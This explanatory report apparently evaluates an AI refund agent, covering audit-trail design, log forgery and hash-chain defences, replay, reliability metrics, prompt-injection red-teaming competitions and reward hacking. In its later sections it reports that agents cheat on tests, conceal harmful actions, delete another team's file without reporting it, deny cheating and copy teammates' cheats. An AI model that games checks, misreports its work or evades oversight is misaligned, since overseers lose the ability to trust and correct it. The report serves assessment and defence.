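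| Metric | What it measures | Full log | Application log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Share of relevant actions that appear at all | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Record fidelity | Average share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action | 100% | 60% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of phases that an auditor can identify | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gap burden | Length of the missing phases | 0 | 4 steps |
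| Structural policy decidability rate | Share of rules that the record can decide | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Attribution completeness | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Integrity strength | Protection against changes, from 0 to 3 | 3 if signed | 0 |

The application log includes the second refund request but no reference number for it, so an auditor cannot tell whether it was a retry of the first request or a separate refund. The recovery phase therefore counts as missing.

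Three further metrics describe how good an audit is. Audit detection latency is the time from a violation until the record contains enough evidence to reveal it, even if nobody may look at the record until much later. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover, and verification cost is the time needed to check the record's integrity.

To apply the definition, the shop or its regulator must set a threshold for each of the seven metrics, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. The coverage rate also can't be calculated from the log alone, because its denominator is the number of actions that really happened.

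### Deleting the approval field

Suppose the log format has no field for approvals. Entry 6 would be missing, along with the references to it in entries 7 and 9. The log would still show that the agent requested £350, that the harness held the request, and that the payment went through seven minutes later. An employee may have approved the payment, or a fault in the harness may have released it. The log would be the same in either case, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent broke the £200 rule.

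Nian and colleagues state the general result that if a field a rule requires is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, the result is "undecidable". Here, the required fields are the amount and the approval. The missing field also affects a class of other rules, such as that only managers may approve refunds above £1,000, or that nobody may approve a refund to themselves. The rules on duplicate refunds and emails are unaffected.

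The proof is short because a rule is decidable, by definition, only if every required field is present. Read literally, this definition would also make the £200 rule undecidable for a £60 refund with no approval record, although that refund complies whether or not anyone approved it. An assessor should therefore list the required fields for each case.

An approval field can also contain too little. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, requires an approval to cover the arguments that determine an action's effect. If entry 6 contained only the word "approved", the agent could have shown the employee a request for £210 and then paid £350. The paper also distinguishes a click in the agent's own chat window from a permission issued by an independent authorisation server. In its constructed example, an email approved only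 by the click breaks the firm's policy if the server's log is complete. If the server has lost its log for the relevant hour, the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation.

Standards do not yet guarantee these fields. According to Zhao and colleagues, a September draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, lists seven minimum audit fields but leaves out arguments such as an email's recipient. The European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, had reached the approval stage by late September, and ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft.

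### What OpenTelemetry traces add

Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through software. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one operation. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* lists a tool call with its call number, the tool's name and type, and the kind of operation. Such a trace would show the order of the refund agent's steps far better than four lines in an application log.

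An audit trail can follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* without containing what the model read, because the convention makes recording the messages sent to the model opt-in. The conventions for agents could also change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status in April 2026.

The larger gap is in recording authority. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the OpenTelemetry standard has fields for an agent's name and version but none for who authorised it to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient. An organisation can add its own fields for approval and authority to each span, and an assessor should ask whether it has.

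### How hash chains and signatures expose changes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the formula hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ) for each entry's hash, where eᵢ is the entry in a fixed format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

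The end of the refund log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Payment not found | 5c1e | 90ab |
| 9 | £350 refund confirmed | 90ab | 3f7d |
| 10 | Email sent | 3f7d | c248 |

Suppose someone at the shop wants the log to show a refund of £150.

1. The forger changes the amount in entry 9. An auditor recomputes that entry's hash, gets 71d0 where the log has 3f7d, and knows that entry 9 has changed.
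2. The forger replaces 3f7d with 71d0. Entry 10 still gives 3f7d as the previous hash, so the break moves there.
3. The forger recomputes entry 10 and everything after it. The chain now verifies, and the auditor sees nothing wrong.
4. To prevent this, the harness signs each hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but a forger without the private key cannot sign the new hashes.
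5. If the forger controls the harness, he has the private key too. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. The rewritten chain will not match what that party holds.

This last measure is called anchoring. Nian and colleagues grade integrity from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed), with append-only and hash-chained logs in between, but have no grade for anchoring or outside custody. This is a weakness because an operator that signs its log with its own key can reach level 3 and still rewrite everything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that append-only logs run within an operator's own domain may reveal tampering but still require the auditor to trust the operator.

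Anchoring protects log entries only from the moment they are anchored. If the shop anchors every hour on the hour, it can rewrite the 10:10 refund undetected until 11:00. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design that combines batches of entries into a single hash and has a timestamping service seal it. In the planned version, a qualified provider under EU law would issue the seal, giving it a legal presumption of integrity. A sealed hash can prove that a log has changed, but nobody can reconstruct the original from it. An outside party therefore also needs a copy of the log that the shop's administrators cannot alter.

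### Why a valid chain can be incomplete or false

Removing entries from the end of a chain leaves every remaining link intact. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the checks caught changed fields and forged signatures but not deleted final entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A crash can also remove final entries. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database loses its last few seconds of writes. In a test with a deliberately weakened database setting, crashes erased seven decisions that the system had already sent to the agent's software, and every chain still passed verification. An anchored entry count would reveal the loss only of entries written before the anchor.

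A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that the harness never wrote, and it protects a false entry as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making a coding agent's harness leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

Records can also lose content without sabotage. When a model sent SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls. Careful reading is a poor remedy because the best AI reader noticed only about half of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones, while the human panel noticed 37% of the altered records.

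### A second writer

Dai and colleagues had a separate process log everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the agent ran. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything only in the log was an omission from the record, and anything only in the record was an invention or a rewrite. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

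The comparison did less well in an earlier test. It caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless feature of the record formats. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not apply to refunds, but the principle should, because it does not depend on the task.

The payment service already keeps a separate record of every payment the refund agent makes, and a mail gateway can do the same for emails. Records of model traffic alone would not be enough. If a faulty harness sent the model a message that a payment had failed when it had gone through, the model company's record would contain the same false message. Dai and colleagues built a comparable case in which the harness reported a failed test as passed, and only their record of the test program itself revealed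 the false report.

Agent frameworks seem to rarely keep such second accounts by default. In the same study, language models inspected the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. People did not check that particular finding, but models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

Zhao and colleagues prove, for a simple model of an audit, that an auditor who has only the company's own log can never confirm that every action complied. The company could have committed one more violation and left it out, and the log would look the same. Showing that the company did not comply is easier, because one proven violation is enough. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask companies to fix the policy, the period, which records will be used and who writes them, and the decision rule before the check begins.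 For example, the shop might claim that every refund above £200 paid in November met version 3 of its limit rule. If the approval log is complete, one £350 refund without an approval would refute the claim. To support it, the auditor has to match every November refund above £200 in the payment service's record to an approval.

An entry can also record approval for an action that never happened. Shaw tested a gate that stores each decision before sending an answer. Under faults, it recorded 287 decisions for requests that received no answer. A log entry approving a refund therefore doesn't prove that the customer received the money.

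### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group built.

Agent Audit, a program that inspects source code without running it, reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

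These numbers are only a proxy for auditability. A tool that accepts unchecked input is dangerous, but the harness may still log every call in full, and a secure tool may keep no log. Nian and colleagues call the link between security and auditability "tight", arguing that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible for forged or altered records, but it is weak evidence of whether a log has an approval field. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. *Hearsay* provides more direct evidence from its inspection of sixteen frameworks, although it covers only one property.

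The results for Aegis, a gate between the model and its tools, are more useful to an assessor. Before each tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the arguments, checks it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the delay, and speed is a poor reason for having no gate. The attack result is weaker evidence because the set was small and hand-picked. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, at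 95% confidence. If the shop's agent makes 300 tool calls an hour, a 1.2% false alarm rate means three or four legitimate calls are blocked or held every hour.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to estimate which agent wrote which part of a text when logs are missing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, and an auditor who holds the keys can later use them to make the estimate. In experiments with four to six agents working together, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words).

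Without any agent identifiers, the method scored only 22% to 24% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. If that score were the share of correct guesses, choosing at random among four to six agents would do about as well. The other methods' much lower scores suggest a stricter measure, but either way an auditor could not base a finding of blame on the result. The method could help show which agent drafted an email to the customer, but not whether anyone approved the refund. The company also has to build it in beforehand.

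Experiments by Nian and colleagues show that parts of an audit trail are practical. They do not show how often a full trail would lead auditors to the right verdict, because the researchers did not fully audit a deployed agent or examine commercial systems.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log this reasoning, including the plans the model rejected. Researchers disagree about how much this text reveals about what caused a decision.

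Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows it and whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of the hint less than 20% of the time. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a hint would be the sentence "I am a lawyer" at the end of a complaint. The agent might pay the refund because of that sentence while its reasoning discusses only the cracked tank.

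*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that a model's written reasoning may contain everything needed to justify an answer even when the model took that answer directly from the prompt. An auditor who finds the reasoning convincing has therefore learned that the decision was defensible, but not why the model made it.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation of a partial refund in a foreign currency is therefore probably more informative than two sentences about an easy case. But the paper also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

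The agent's reasoning is worth logging, but only as a record of what the model wrote. Investigators should give it more weight when it counts against the agent, and should not close a case because it contains an innocent explanation. If the text contains a plan to split a £350 refund into two payments to avoid the limit, an investigator has a strong lead and can check it against the payments.

### Whether a run can be replayed

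An investigator might hope to settle such questions by running the agent again. "Replay" can mean several different things, and *NovaFabric* (2026) accordingly attaches a separate guarantee to each of its replay modes. The main possibilities are:

| Method | New model calls? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Step through the stored record | No | What the log contains |
| Run the harness with stored model and tool replies | No | Whether the software turns the same replies into the same actions |
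| Run the model again on the stored input | Yes | How often the model makes the same choice |

Running the harness on stored replies is the most dependable way to test a repair. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay parts of a run from the record and execute the rest with new code. For the lost payment confirmation, the shop could feed the original timeout to its repaired harness and see whether the harness checks with the payment service before paying again. Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures with simulated models. The tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time.

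Hidden state can make a replay differ from the original run even when the replay makes no new model calls. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the stored code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text, but four runs left different data behind.

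In another case, two replays matched on every check. When the researchers then sent both the same password-reset request, the visible replies were the same but the data in the databases differed, because the random-number generators were in different states. The refund agent would have this problem if its harness generated payment references at random and the log did not record them.

Running the model again may not reproduce the original output. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next word. Willison (2025) quotes research that attributes this mainly to batching. A server handles several requests together, and the size of the batch changes with demand, which slightly alters the calculations. A company that runs its own model can avoid the variation, but doing so slows the model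 down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Most companies rent a model and do not have this choice.

Matching decisions also do not prove that an agent took the same steps in each run. In synthetic data-repair tasks in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), one agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first.

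An investigator can still learn from repeated runs. Suppose the shop gives the model the stored complaint 50 times with the sentence about the lawyer and 50 times without it. If the agent pays 41 times with the sentence and 6 times without, the sentence clearly affects its decisions. That doesn't prove what happened in the original run, but it is better evidence than the model's own explanation. The test requires the original input and the same model version, which the model company may have withdrawn.

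### Privacy and storage

Storage is a small obstacle for an agent of this size. At 100 complaints an hour, the shop handles 72,000 in a 30-day month. If each complaint needs five model calls, with 100 kilobytes of input per call, the inputs fill 36 gigabytes. Much of that text is the same instructions and tool descriptions. If these take up 90 of the 100 kilobytes, the shop can store them once and keep about 3.6 gigabytes a month.

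Personal data is the harder problem because complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes health details, and a tamper-evident log is designed to make deletion difficult. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes that such a system gathers the most heavily regulated data in the component that is hardest to change. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, keeping a log is itself a use of personal data. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) mentions that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 because its logs held too much information about people's deletion requests.

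One solution is to keep the personal content outside the chain. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, while the content is stored in encrypted fields. The company can later erase those fields, and the chain still verifies. However, a plain fingerprint can reveal the content if there are few possible values. A refund of up to £1,000 has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the software has to combine the content with a secret random number before hashing it, and erase that number along with the content.

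*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* points out that the key to an audit log usually belongs to the party under audit, so encryption alone does not settle who can read the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varying access by reader, so that auditors see everything and engineers see only operational data, and recording who has read the log. It also recommends keeping the log's structure for the legal retention period and deleting its content sooner.

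If the shop deletes the complaint and the photos too early, an auditor can still check that an employee approved £350 for order 5521 before payment, but not whether the tank was cracked. The shop should therefore keep them for as long as a customer can reasonably dispute the decision, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

Some rules can be checked with less data than companies tend to keep. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets one agent prove to another that a trade is below a limit without revealing the amount. The shop could use the same method to prove that a refund was under £200. It suits fixed limits, but it would not help an auditor who needs to know whether the customer was owed £60 or £150.

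## Repeated-run, perturbation and adversarial tests

An audit trail can show how an agent handled one complaint, but to find out how it will probably handle the next thousand, a tester has to run it repeatedly, vary the conditions and try to make it misbehave. Rabanser and colleagues set out a detailed method for repeated runs and varied conditions. They leave out deliberate attacks, which other researchers measure mainly through public competitions.

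### Twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What the tester calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs of the same task |
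| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequences of actions are |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faulty tools, divided by the normal success rate |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when tool names and data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
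| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
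| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, among tasks with a breach |

Suppose the refund agent receives the same complaint five times and decides it correctly four times. Its success rate p is 0.8, so its outcome consistency on that complaint is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If 0.8 is its true rate and the runs are independent, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five in a row right and a 99.97% chance of getting at least one of five right. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k. It suits cases where a person will choose the best of several drafts, but a shop that pays out on the first run should look at the chance that every run succeeds.

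An agent that always fails at a task also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. With a true success rate of p and K runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 would score 0.49 on average with five runs and 0.37 with fifty, because a few runs often agree by chance. Assessors shouldn't compare consistency scores from tests with different numbers of runs.

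The sequence of actions can matter even when the outcome doesn't change. In one run, the refund agent looks up the order, pays the refund and emails the customer. In another, it looks up the order, emails the customer and then pays. If the payment service fails in the second run, the agent has already told the customer that the money is on its way. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the metric that compares the mix gives 1. The metric for sequence counts the fewest actions a tester would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1. Here the tester would have to replace two of the three actions, so the score is 0.33.

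For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. Suppose it gives 90% for every complaint and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to choose which complaints to send to staff. Discrimination measures whether the confidence ratings help with that choice. The Brier score combines the two properties. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it would be 0.91 for this agent.

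The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses only the Brier score for predictability. This is a weakness because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would get only 0.76, although its confidence is exactly as uninformative as that of a more accurate agent that always gives its own average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but part of a rise in the overall score could come from higher accuracy alone.

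#### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for a minor breach, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger in 1 of 100 complaints, and this counts as a serious breach, its safety score is 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

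Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint. Pan and colleagues also describe most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. The separate score still has the same problem, to a lesser degree. An agent with a minor breach in 4 of 100 complaints would also get 0.99, and most people would much prefer that agent. An assessor should ask for the number of serious breaches and what each one was.

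### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, so it resembles the shop much more closely than GAIA does.

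The researchers ran each task five times. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the names and formats in the tools, and injected connection, login and tool faults with a probability of 0.2. They used a language model to check the records for any rules the agent had broken.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains on τ-bench were moderate, and on GAIA there were hardly any. The separate dimensions moved quite differently:

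- Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to do a task. Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.
- Most models did nearly as well with injected faults and changed formats as without them. They differed much more in how they coped with reworded instructions.
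- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

It is odd that a model can cope with a broken tool and then fail because somebody wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Part of the explanation may be that the injected faults were fairly easy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice, and near-perfect scores are a sign that a test no longer separates good agents from mediocre ones. (A task that succeeds despite a fault may also leave a duplicate payment behind, which takes a different kind of test to find.)

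#### How far the results carry

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for all the models on the 26 tasks than on the full set, and calibration was also better. An agent that confidently gives a right answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score should therefore find out who checked the answer key.

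Twenty-six tasks are enough to show that agents are inconsistent, but far too few to show that serious breaches are rare. With five runs of each task, an agent could complete all 130 runs without a serious breach and still have a breach rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the runs are independent, and runs of the same task are not.

Each benchmark also used a single harness, and a different one could change the scores. Pan and colleagues add that the ranking of agents can depend on the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge. The judge here was a language model, which makes mistakes. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, to remove deliberate randomness. If the shop's agent runs at a higher temperature, its tester should use that temperature too.

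The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. By December 2026, their makers had moved on to GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the finding of slow progress covers the period up to mid-2026 and may or may not hold for the later models. The method does not depend on the model, and the shop could apply it to its own complaints in a few days.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be acceptable for drafting refund decisions that an employee checks, but not for paying the refunds itself. They also warn that developers could tune an agent to score well without fixing the underlying faults. The shop can make this harder by drawing new test complaints each time it runs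 the tests.

### Public competitions to attack agents

Timeouts and unusual phrasings happen by accident, but fraudsters choose their inputs. Measuring an agent's resistance to fraudsters therefore requires testers who act like them, which security specialists call red teaming.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public challenge in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Their average success rate was 5.7% when they gave the agent instructions directly and 27.1% when they hid the instructions in other material that it read. For prohibited actions, as opposed to prohibited text, hidden instructions worked 36.8% of the time. The refund agent reads complaints, photos and order notes, so it is exposed to hidden instructions, the more successful kind of attack.

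Success rates in these studies depend heavily on the denominator. Dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million gives 3.4%, but the average success rate in the same challenge was 12.7%, presumably because the average counts whole interactions, each of which may take several attempts.

A later competition focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The second condition makes the test harder for attackers, so the rate of harmful actions, concealed or not, may be higher. It also makes the test more realistic, because an employee who reads only the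 refund agent's final reply, "Complaint resolved, customer informed", has no reason to check where the money went.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse that competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and that more capable models were not always more secure. Some attacks worked across many models and situations. Attacks that succeeded against the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones too, but seldom the other way round.

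The gap remains with newer models. The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, held another public challenge from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Gray Swan's challenges include attempts to elicit forbidden text as well as attacks on agents, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the models would behave with tools.

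#### From one attempt to a thousand

A rate of 0.3% sounds reassuring until someone makes a thousand attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
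| 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises the chance of success, but repeating an attack won't help if the agent doesn't have the weakness it targets. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes a test by CAISI's predecessor in which repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, a single repeat would have raised it to 82%. The repeated attacks apparently failed on some tasks and succeeded easily on others.

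Reports also mix single-attempt failure rates with rates over repeated attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a failure rate of 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test for hidden instructions. The same model had a rate of 11.4% in the November challenge. The two tests differ, but most of the gap could come from counting 15 attempts instead of one.

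### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

The easiest security test is to run a published list of attacks. If the supplier of the refund agent runs 200 of them and all fail, the usual formula puts the true success rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence, provided that future attacks are a random sample of the same kind. A fraudster has no reason to choose attacks at random. The supplier may also have trained the model on that list or written a filter for it.

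CAISI makes this point about agent security tests in general, noting that models are increasingly robust to known, static attacks, while real attackers look for new ones and tailor them to a particular target and its defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that, on a benchmark derived from the researchers' challenge, the success rate of attacks approached 100% for most models within ten attempts. The attacks also worked on models that had not taken part in the challenge.

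A fixed list of attacks is still useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. If version 4.2 resisted all 200 attacks and version 4.3 resists only 188, something has gone wrong, and the shop can find that out overnight. The result gives only a minimum for the agent's vulnerability, which could be much higher.

To estimate the maximum, the shop needs testers who can see whether a defence holds and adapt their approach. The test report should state how many attempts they made, how long they had, what they knew about the defences and whether they attacked the whole agent or only its model. Their motivation also matters. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the prize money is $300,000, which is generous for a contest but may be small compared with what a criminal could earn from an agent with access to a company's bank account.

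The report should also give the external effect of each successful attack. The harness caps each refund at £200, but an attacker who has found wording that works can reuse it. Twenty-five refunds of £200 would use up the shop's £5,000 tolerance for wrong payments, so limiting the number of similar refunds per day may protect the shop better than another small improvement to the model.

### Agents that cheat without an attacker

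An agent can also break the rules to make its work look successful. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good result by exploiting a flaw in how someone checks the work. If the shop judged its refund agent by the number of complaints closed, the agent might close difficult complaints without resolving them.

Gray Swan launched its tracker in early December 2026, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

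| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar rates is uncertain. But chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. The shop's choice of model therefore affects safety as well as price.

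The tracker has some strengths as evidence. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, publishes its results and pays for the public tests itself. But assessors should bear in mind that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. A good score on one measure also does not imply a good score on another. Google's newest models cheated more than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

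#### What cheating does to test results

Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs individually. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

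Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour for the agents and warned them that cheating meant automatic failure, which reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating, and the warnings made cheating worse in four.

Earlier checks had found far fewer cases. When CAISI reviewed its own transcripts of 40 such tasks, it found three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3, another OpenAI model. The methods and models differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is real and how much comes from closer reading. Either way, someone has to read the transcripts, because the pass mark alone does not show how the agent got it.

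Asking an agent whether it cheated is easier than testing it, but doesn't work well. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

These are mostly programming and hacking tests, where an automatic checker decides what counts as success and a clever agent can study the checker. Refund decisions offer fewer chances to exploit a checker. The most similar risk for the shop is a test environment that contains the answers, such as an order database that still shows the final outcome of each old complaint. The agent could then score perfectly by copying the staff's decisions.

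### Cheating that spreads between agents

A large shop might run ten copies of its refund agent and let them share notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives strong reasons against multiplying the copies' individual failure rates to estimate how often several of them fail together.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% of the time when the record contained only honest work.

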